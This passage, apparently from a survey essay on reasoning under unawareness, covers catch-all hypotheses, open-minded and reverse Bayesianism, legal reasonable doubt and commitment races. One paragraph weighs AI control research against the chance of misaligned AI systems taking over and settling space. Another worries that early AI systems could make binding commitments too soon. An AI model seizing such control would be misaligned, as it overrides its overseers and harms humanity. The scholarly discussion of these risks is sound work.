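Alice runs into trouble if she has never thought of crazy predictors. Every driver on her list swerves when faced with her commitment, so she commits to daring and expects a payoff of 0. Then the other driver dares, which she had given a probability of zero. Seeing this happen makes her think of the possibility she had missed.

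If Alice is *closed-minded*, she ignores the discovery and keeps to her plan, and they crash if the predictor is crazy. If she is *open-minded*, she asks what probability she should have given to crazy predictors at the start, had she thought of them, and then follows the policy that would have been best given that probability. If her answer is 1/2, she swerves and gets −1.

The open-minded Alice is still updateless, so she doesn't just react to what she has seen. Someone who did would always swerve at this point, because −1 is better than −10. If Alice decides that crazy predictors deserved a probability of only 1/20, she will keep daring even though she may be about to crash, because always daring would have been the better policy on average.

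Being open-minded can make Alice worse off. A normal predictor can foresee that if he dares, she will think of crazy predictors, give them a probability above 1/10 and swerve. So he takes advantage of her by daring, which makes her aware of something true, and she gets −1. If she had been closed-minded, he would have swerved and she would have got 0.

Macé and colleagues consider a compromise in which Alice is open-minded except when this would let someone exploit her. In this game, she would then keep daring and crash into every crazy predictor she met. Macé and colleagues prefer full open-mindedness and accept that others can sometimes exploit it. If Alice had known about crazy predictors from the beginning and given them the same probability, she would have swerved anyway, and normal predictors would have exploited that too.

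Readers questioned this point in an online discussion, *open minded updatelessness*. One of them, Dagon, argued that any way of revoking a commitment gives up value, and that Alice should instead allow for imperfections in her model when she first decides. Macé and colleagues agreed that she should include a catch-all hypothesis, which might keep her from making a bad commitment. But including one doesn't settle whether she should keep a commitment she has already made when she later discovers a specific possibility.

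Daniel Kokotajlo had a different worry, that if people know Alice revises her plans when her awareness grows, they will compete to make her aware of threats that suit them, and she will give in. Macé and colleagues replied that this only gives people a reason to tell her things she would have wanted to know from the start. That answers the complaint that she is reasoning badly, but it doesn't make the threats less useful to the people who make them. An opponent who can choose which possibilities she discovers, and when, still has some control over her.

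Kokotajlo had already described the pressure to commit first in *The "Commitment Races" problem* (2019). Macé and colleagues fear that this pressure could push early advanced AI systems into binding commitments before they have thought of enough possibilities. For example, a system might be unaware that the other side in a negotiation has an idea of fairness and will refuse to compromise on it.

### Searching on when nothing is missing

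The opposite mistake is to keep looking, or keep hedging, when the list is already complete. Suppose nothing is missing from the mechanic's list, but she reserves a probability of 0.30 for "something else". She then treats the pump as only 63 percent likely to be at fault and pays $50 for the test, when skipping it would have cost $25 on average. She loses $25 per car, compared with the $42.50 she lost by ignoring a catch-all that deserved 0.30. She can't tell that she is wasting money, because a test that confirms what she thought doesn't show whether the precaution was needed.

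Alice's two possible mistakes are more unequal. If she is ready to swerve and the predictor is normal, she loses 1 compared with always daring. If she always dares and the predictor is crazy, she loses 9 compared with swerving. The threshold is 1/10 because the two expected losses are equal when *p* has that value. If the payoff for a crash were only −2, the threshold would be 1/2, and she could reasonably ignore some possibilities that she can't reasonably ignore now.

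It can also be right to stop searching when the list is probably incomplete. Suppose there is a 60 percent chance that a mechanic's list is missing a cause. If it is, another hour of searching has a 25 percent chance of finding the cause, which would save $250. The hour is worth 0.6 × 0.25 × $250 = $37.50 on average. If she could earn $80 by spending it on another car, she should stop. She can do so without concluding that her list is complete, and she should remember that she hasn't shown it is.

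Longer lists have their own problems. Gelman and Shalizi say that including every model compatible with what a statistician knows would produce "a mess we simply could not work with". A person who refused to act until she had ruled out every unlisted danger would be even worse off. Ord and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't somehow destroy the world. They answer that, without a plausible mechanism, *not* dropping it seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the two worries cancel out. An unlisted possibility is a reason to hesitate only if it seems to count more against one option than against the other.

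Delay can also destroy an opportunity. A homeowner can insure against lightning only before it strikes. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) applies this to two great powers, each with an even chance of using advanced AI to gain control of 10,000 units of future resources and leave the other with 1. If each power cares about the order of magnitude of its share, it values the gamble the same as a guaranteed 100 units, so both would much rather agree now to take 5,000 each. If they spend years looking for considerations they may have missed, they may learn which of them will win, and the winner will no longer have a reason to share.

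Forethought suggests that parties can sometimes commit early and leave room for discoveries, for instance by agreeing to cancel a deal if later reflection shows it was badly conceived. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years, partly because its signatories didn't know how valuable Antarctica's resources would be. But a country that has become stronger by the time of a review can demand better terms, and countries that expect this may spend the years before it competing to become stronger.

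## How much probability to keep for possibilities not considered

A mechanic can lose money by keeping too little or too much probability for a fault she hasn't considered. Under the completeness inference, that probability is zero. Few people would defend zero on reflection, so she has to decide how much to keep. To update that probability by Bayes' theorem, she also has to say how likely her evidence would be if the fault were one she hasn't thought of, and it isn't clear that anyone can do that.

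### A penny and "something else"

Several statisticians debated this in a discussion published in 1962. In *The “catch-all” factor*, Barnard objected that probabilities add up to 1 only if the list covers every possibility, and that nobody can list all the hypotheses that might explain some data. Savage replied that anyone can complete a list by adding "something else". He admitted that the probability of the data given "something else" would be vague, but thought that "something else" was usually very improbable.

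Barnard then asked how likely a penny is to land heads given "something else". Nobody can say, because "something else" isn't a definite claim about the penny. Suppose a statistician gives a probability of 0.45 to the penny being fair, 0.45 to its landing heads 80 percent of the time, and 0.10 to something else. She tosses it five times and gets five heads. Let *x* be the chance of five heads given "something else". *x* could be anything from 0 to 1.

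| | Before | Chance of five heads | After, if *x* = 0 | After, if *x* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | 0.45 | 0.031 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Heads 80 percent of the time | 0.45 | 0.328 | 0.91 | 0.56 |
| Something else | 0.10 | *x* | 0 | 0.38 |

Her probability that the penny lands heads 80 percent of the time could now be anywhere from 56 to 91 percent, so not knowing *x* affects every row. More data can widen this range. After twenty heads in a row, it runs from 5 percent to more than 99.9 percent. *x* could still be large, because an unlisted cause, such as a penny with two heads, would produce twenty heads every time. Twenty tosses can come out in about a million ways, and the probabilities of all these sequences given "something else" have to add up to 1, but most of that total could belong to twenty heads.

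The comparison between the two listed hypotheses doesn't depend on *x*. After five heads, the biased penny is 10.5 times as probable as the fair one, whatever "something else" might predict. Savage thought such comparisons were often enough for scientists. His example was the melting point of californium, a radioactive metal. Even a list of every temperature would leave out the possibilities that californium might turn straight from solid to gas or soften gradually like glass. A chemist can still calculate how probable each melting point is, assuming there is one.

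Dennis Lindley, another Bayesian, called Barnard's objection a red herring. He said a posterior probability only compares the hypotheses people have suggested so far, and if somebody proposes "a brilliant new hypothesis" tomorrow, statisticians will include it. When asked whether the new hypothesis would then have had a probability of zero the day before, he said no, because he kept a probability of ε for hypotheses nobody had suggested. Mathematicians use ε for very small quantities, but Barnard answered that this probability could be anything up to 1, and that "choice of letter has an emotional significance".

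Barnard also doubted that such probabilities could guide action. Suppose a statistician considers a different list of alternatives for each of two pennies and concludes each time that the penny is fair with probability one third. Lindley would have bet at 2 to 1 in both cases. Barnard said this made sense only if the bettor knew that each list included the truth. I. J. Good suggested a conditional bet, which is called off if the truth turns out not to be on the list. But people usually can't call off an action like this. For example, a customer who pays for a new fuel pump can't cancel the purchase because the fault was somewhere else.

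### Splitting the catch-all when a new theory arrives

Many philosophers have accepted that the catch-all can't have a definite probability and tried to do without one. Sterkenburg and de Heide (2021), in *On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism*, trace this approach to Abner Shimony. In 1970 Shimony proposed that scientists calculate with a limited list of "seriously proposed hypotheses" and add to it whenever somebody seriously proposes another.

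In 2016 Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn turned the idea into a procedure that they call open-minded Bayesianism. If the catch-all has probability τ, each listed hypothesis gets 1 − τ times the probability it would have if the list were complete. Wenmackers and Romeijn give no value to τ or to the probability of the data given the catch-all, so a person's opinion is a set of probability assignments, one for each way of filling in the missing numbers. When somebody thinks of a new theory, she splits the catch-all's probability between that theory and a new, smaller catch-all.

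Suppose the statistician who saw five heads now thinks of the two-headed penny. She decides that she would have given all three hypotheses the same probability at the start, then updates on the tosses. If one of the three is true, the probability is 74 percent that the penny has two heads, 24 percent that it is biased, and 2 percent that it is fair. The biased penny is still 10.5 times as probable as the fair one. The five heads count in favour of a hypothesis that she hadn't thought of when she saw them. An ordinary Bayesian can't allow this, because an unlisted hypothesis stays at zero.

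Between discoveries of new hypotheses, the open-minded Bayesian can leave the catch-all out of her calculations and say only what is probable if the truth is on her list. Her position is then much like Lindley's, and Barnard's complaint still applies. She has a procedure for responding to a new hypothesis but not for deciding how strongly to expect one.

Sterkenburg and de Heide show that the open-minded Bayesian may never learn the truth, even after somebody has proposed it. An ordinary Bayesian whose list contains the true hypothesis will, with probability 1, end up assigning the correct probabilities to the next observation. The open-minded Bayesian has the same guarantee if new hypotheses eventually stop arriving, but an endless supply of false ones can prevent this. Suppose a coin lands heads 90 percent of the time, and she already has this hypothesis on her list. Every so often, someone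 proposes that the next toss is sure to be tails, and she gives each such proposal a probability of 15 percent. Even if she is otherwise convinced of the truth, her probability of tails jumps to 23.5 percent each time, so it never settles at the correct 10 percent.

Making the reasoner take the earlier tosses into account doesn't solve the problem, because people usually invent new hypotheses to fit data they already have. If a hypothesis "predicts" ten past tosses perfectly, an initial probability of 1 in 200 is enough for it to end up above 10 percent. After a hundred tosses, 1 in a quadrillion is enough.

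Sterkenburg and de Heide restore a version of the guarantee with two changes. They give the catch-all a definite probability, so that new hypotheses have to share a limited amount. They also treat each new hypothesis as if it had predicted the past data as well as the reasoner did, so that it can gain only by predicting what comes next. John Earman objected in 1992 that if every new theory takes its probability from the catch-all, later ones will start with too little to have a real chance. Here, that shrinking probability is part of what protects the reasoner from an endless series of bad hypotheses. But the second change also means that the five heads that so strongly suggested a two-headed penny no longer count in favor of that hypothesis. A reasoner has to choose between giving a new hypothesis credit for explaining past data and protecting herself against hypotheses made up to fit that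 data.

### Whether a new idea should disturb old comparisons

In the penny example, the new hypothesis left the ratio between the old ones alone. The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø made this into a general rule in 2013, which they call *reverse Bayesianism*. If *A* and *B* are two incompatible possibilities that a person already had in mind, and P and P⁺ are her probabilities before and after her awareness grows, then

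P(*A*)/P(*B*) = P⁺(*A*)/P⁺(*B*).

Suppose a mechanic gives probabilities of 0.50 to the battery, 0.30 to the starter and 0.20 to the fuel pump. She then thinks of a blown fuse and gives it 0.20. Under the rule, the other probabilities shrink proportionally, to 0.40, 0.24 and 0.16. If she later rules out the fuse, ordinary Bayesian updating returns them to 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, so the adjustment she made when she thought of the fuse was the same update in reverse. The rule appeals to people who think a reasoner shouldn't change more of her opinions than a discovery requires.

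Steele and Stefánsson argue that it often requires more. In one of their examples, a man sees his partner, who had said she would be working late, enter his best friend's house. He thinks an affair is much more likely than a warm friendship. Another friend then suggests that the two may be planning his birthday party, which hadn't occurred to him. An affair now seems less likely *relative to* a friendship, as it should. Unlike the fuse, which was a separate rival to the other explanations, the party gives two friends a reason to meet in secret, so friendship now explains what he saw much better than before.

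Supporters of reverse Bayesianism might retreat to the weaker rule that the old probabilities stay the same *given that the truth is one of the old possibilities*. Steele and Stefánsson call this rule Awareness Rigidity and reject it with another example. A woman going to a cinema that shows only foreign films wonders whether tonight's will be a thriller or a comedy. She then realizes that the difficulty of the language also matters, because her French and German are poor. She knows the owner is simple-minded, so she expects a film in simple language, which she associates with thrillers. A thriller now seems more likely to her than before, even though she hasn't added any new kind of film to her list, so the truth is still certain to be one of the old possibilities.

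A defender could say that the woman first became aware of language difficulty, with all her old ratios intact, and then immediately changed her mind about the film in light of it. Steele and Stefánsson find this artificial, since nothing happened between the two steps that could have taught her anything. Knowing that the ratios were briefly intact also wouldn't help her much, because she wants to know what to believe once she has thought the matter through.

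A more radical objection is that the rule would rarely or never apply. In *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, de Canson cites Patrick Maher and Anna Mahtani for arguments that awareness growth is much rarer than most of the literature assumes, or doesn't happen at all. The man in the example had presumably heard of birthday parties, and might have had an opinion about this one if asked. That reply is less convincing for nineteenth-century physicists and special relativity, another of Steele and Stefánsson's examples. None of the physicists already had an opinion about relativity that they could have given if asked, and learning of the theory changed their views on old questions about the speed of light.

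Reverse Bayesianism is still a reasonable starting point. When the mechanic thinks of a new cause, she can ask whether it changes how likely the old ones are relative to each other. A blown fuse that affects only the fuel pump probably doesn't, so she can reduce their probabilities by the same proportion. A faulty alternator does, because it lets the battery run down, so she should raise the battery's probability relative to the starter's.

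### Finding evidence about the unknown

De Canson argues that a reasoner can sometimes sensibly give the catch-all a probability, which most of these proposals deny. Suppose a woman who has never heard of short stories receives a wrapped book and wonders whether it is a novel or a collection of poems. If she knows that the friend who gave it to her loves experimental literature, she has good reason to think it is probably neither. What she knows about her friend bears directly on whether the book is "something else", even though she can't say what else it might be. A physicist who knows how many past theories have failed may likewise think that the right theory is probably one that nobody has formulated.

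Knowing exactly what a hypothesis means doesn't always make its probability easier to judge. If the woman had never talked about books with her friend, she would understand "novel" and "poems" perfectly well and have no idea which was more likely. De Canson concludes that the catch-all is a proposition like any other, about which people have more or less evidence. On this view, becoming aware of a new possibility always means splitting something a person already had an opinion about. When the woman learns of short stories, she splits "something else" into "short stories" and "something else still".

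De Canson also argues that a Bayesian can't avoid the catch-all by declining to mention it. Anyone with a probability for rain has one for no rain, and anyone with a probability for "a novel or poems" has one for "neither". The mechanic is in much the same position. With the costs in the earlier example, she should skip the fuel pump test only if "something else" has a probability below one ninth. Whether or not she runs the test, her choice makes sense only if the probability is on one side of that figure, even if she refuses to state a probability.

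These examples mostly show how to estimate the probability of the catch-all. Barnard also asked for the probability of the data *given* the catch-all, and records can sometimes supply this too. Suppose the mechanic tests herself on the garage's records of 400 old breakdowns and finds that the true cause was missing from her list in 20 of them. The horn had also stopped working in 12 of those 20 cars, but in only 19 of the other 380. So a dead horn has a probability of 60 percent given the catch-all and 5 percent otherwise. When the next car comes in with a dead horn, she can raise the probability that its fault is missing from her list from 5 percent (20/400) to 39 percent (12/31), without knowing what the missing fault is.

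This answers Barnard for recurring problems whose solutions someone eventually finds. It is of little help to a physicist with only one universe to explain, because the record of discarded theories comes from other questions and from people who knew less. She might use that record to argue for a catch-all of 20 percent or 80 percent, and de Canson offers no way to choose between them. De Canson does say that philosophers who think so little evidence calls for a range of probabilities could use a range here too.

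### When a court may presume that its list is complete

A judge or juror can't consult a long record of earlier trials of the same murder. Jellema (2022), in *Reasonable Doubt from Unconceived Alternatives*, argues that a criminal court should presume its list of possible explanations is complete unless it has good reason to believe that plausible ones are missing. If it does, it should find reasonable doubt and acquit, even if no one can say what the missing explanation might be.

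Courts usually compare a few stories about what happened, such as the prosecution's and the defence's. Jellema explains why they can't just add "something else happened" to the list. If the court asks which story best explains the evidence, "something else happened" will always lose, because a bare negation explains nothing. In Dellsén's example of a break-in, even the story that aliens wrecked the house while dancing to ska music would explain the evidence better.

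Probability thresholds are no easier to use. Writers on evidence have suggested that proof beyond reasonable doubt requires a probability of guilt of 0.90, 0.95 or 0.99. Suppose a judge requires 0.95 and thinks the probability of guilt is 0.97 if the truth is among the stories told in court. She can convict only if the probability of innocent explanations nobody has thought of is below about 2 percent, and she has no way to tell whether it is 1 percent or 3 percent. Jellema notes that guessing too high makes it hard to prove anything, while guessing too low leaves no room for a plausible alternative that turns up later.

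Jellema compares this with a witness the police never interviewed. A court may be able to guess which side the testimony would have helped, for instance if one side kept the witness away, but it can't tell how much the testimony would have helped.

There is good reason to suspect a missing explanation if the police focused on one suspect from the start and never looked for evidence of others. The same is true if none of the stories is believable, for example because the prosecution's and the defence's both contain impossible jumps in time. Jellema holds that what matters is whether the evidence points to missing explanations, and rejects an account by Amalia Amaya that depends on how responsibly the decision-makers behaved. Conscientious jurors can therefore be wrong to convict if the evidence in front of them suggests that the investigation was too narrow.

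Jellema's claim that a court can't put a probability on "something else happened" is in some tension with his request that it judge whether plausible missing explanations are *likely* to exist. A court that can judge this has a rough probability for the catch-all, based on the kind of evidence de Canson describes. The presumption is better understood as a way to handle a probability that nobody can measure precisely. The court treats it as zero until something raises it clearly above the level that would matter, and then treats it as too high to convict.

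A court also has more reason to make this presumption than most reasoners do. The defence lawyer's job is to find an innocent explanation, so if nobody has suggested one by the end of a well-defended trial, that is some evidence that there isn't a plausible one. The mechanic has no one whose job is to prove her list incomplete. She is therefore more likely to be wrong if she presumes by default that it is complete, though a wrong repair does far less harm than a wrongful conviction.

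### Suspending judgment or acting on a best guess

DiGiovanni argues that people who want to do the most good for everyone should, by default, suspend judgment about which actions achieve it. *CFP*, the EA Forum's 2026 call for entries to the competition that West also entered, summarizes the argument as a claim that evidence about long-run consequences is too coarse to compare actions. According to DiGiovanni, such people have no good grounds for assigning any particular probability to the catch-all, or any particular value if it is true. They should therefore consider every reasonable combination of probability and value. One action is better than another only if it has the higher expected value in all of them. Otherwise the two are incomparable.

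One of DiGiovanni's calculations concerns research on AI control, methods for preventing AI systems from doing harm even if their training has gone wrong. Suppose the research lowers the chance that such systems take over and settle space by 2 percentage points and raises the chance that well-meaning people do so by 1 point, and that the future run by AI would be worth 0.7 on some scale. The research is then slightly good (+0.0058) if the future run by people would be worth 2.0, but bad (−0.0122) if it would be worth only 0.2. DiGiovanni regards both 2.0 and 0.2 as reasonable guesses, so a person using this method can't conclude that the research is better than doing nothing.

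If two options are equally good, any small advantage makes one of them better, but this needn't be so if they are incomparable. DiGiovanni imagines someone who can't tell whether pausing AI development would make a catastrophe less likely, and who gives some weight to the nearly 34,000 people who signed an open letter in favour of a pause. If the number rises to 40,000, she has a little more evidence for pausing, but DiGiovanni thinks she still needn't favour it.

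A reasoner who suspends judgment still has to decide what to do, and will have to choose on other grounds. It may be hard to find any rule for such choices, since *A simple impossibility result about rational decisionmaking under unawareness* proves that three plausible principles conflict: choices should depend only on the consequences of actions, they should not depend on how the actions are labeled, and a rational person offered a different way of choosing would keep her own.

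Defenders of acting on a best guess replied in 2026 that unawareness affects every decision. Someone eating a sandwich can't rule out a danger she has never thought of, but she eats it anyway. DiGiovanni answers that people understand sandwiches fairly well and have eaten many of them safely. The defenders say that no past sandwich is exactly like this one, so she is already relying on imperfect comparisons, as political forecasters do with events that have no close precedent. They think predictability declines gradually from a dice roll to the far future, with no point at which guessing becomes illegitimate.

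The defenders are probably right that there is no sharp line. But the sandwich eater and the forecaster both find out how their guesses turned out and can use the results to decide how far to trust the next one, while nobody has ever checked a guess about the next million years against the outcome. This difference also weakens the defenders' comparison with mathematicians who correctly sense that a conjecture is true long before they can prove it. Mathematicians have good reason to trust these hunches because proofs have later confirmed many of them.

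The defenders also argue that unknown considerations cancel out on average. Suppose Alice has two hidden piles of objects, and an observer has to guess which is heavier. Alice is right-handed, which is a weak reason to favour the right pile, but she reads from left to right, which is a weak reason to favour the left. The defenders say the observer can reasonably expect the piles to balance, and that he should lean one way as soon as he learns anything further. One critic answered that this is easy only because he knew almost nothing to begin with. If he had substantial evidence on both sides and no idea how to weigh it, learning that a breeze had blown a little dust from one pile to the other wouldn't settle which pile he should favour.

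This disagreement is about whether "I can't tell" should count as 50 percent. In a bet on Alice's piles, the observer might as well treat it that way, since he has to pick a side and can't do better. For someone deciding where to give money, a best guess this weak may be worth acting on when nothing else is at stake, but it gives her little reason to override an ordinary obligation or to stop looking for better evidence.

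Another reply concerns the standard that DiGiovanni sets. *A challenge to Premise 1 of the unawareness argument* restates it as a claim about what people would conclude if they were ideal reasoners who could add up all the consequences, and points out that one can argue indirectly for what they would conclude. A patient can have good reason to believe that a specialist would recommend surgery without being able to work through the case as the specialist would. But she needs some evidence about specialists, and it is less clear what would count as evidence about a reasoner who can see every consequence. West's bound on reversals doesn't provide that evidence, because it covers only what a person could work out from concepts she already has.

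The competition's judges, who included DiGiovanni, didn't find the replies decisive. Aldred and Tremlett report that the judges gave first place to Elliott Thornley but withheld a further prize of up to $50,000.

Some defenders give up adding consequences. They say a donor who prefers a well-tested malaria charity to an untested one has found a strong reason for one and no comparable reason for the other, without summing all the future effects of each. In the same way, people expect the sun to rise tomorrow without having ruled out every unknown process that might prevent it. This is close to Jellema's presumption, since the donor treats her list of reasons as complete until something suggests that it isn't. But Jellema's presumption lapses when there is good reason to suspect that something important is missing, and DiGiovanni offers the history of reversed judgments as such a reason. Expectations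 about sunrises have no similar history of reversals. That history has little bearing on a donor who cares only about how many children survive malaria, so she can go on presuming that her list is complete. A donor who cares about every later consequence of their survival first has to decide how much the history shows.
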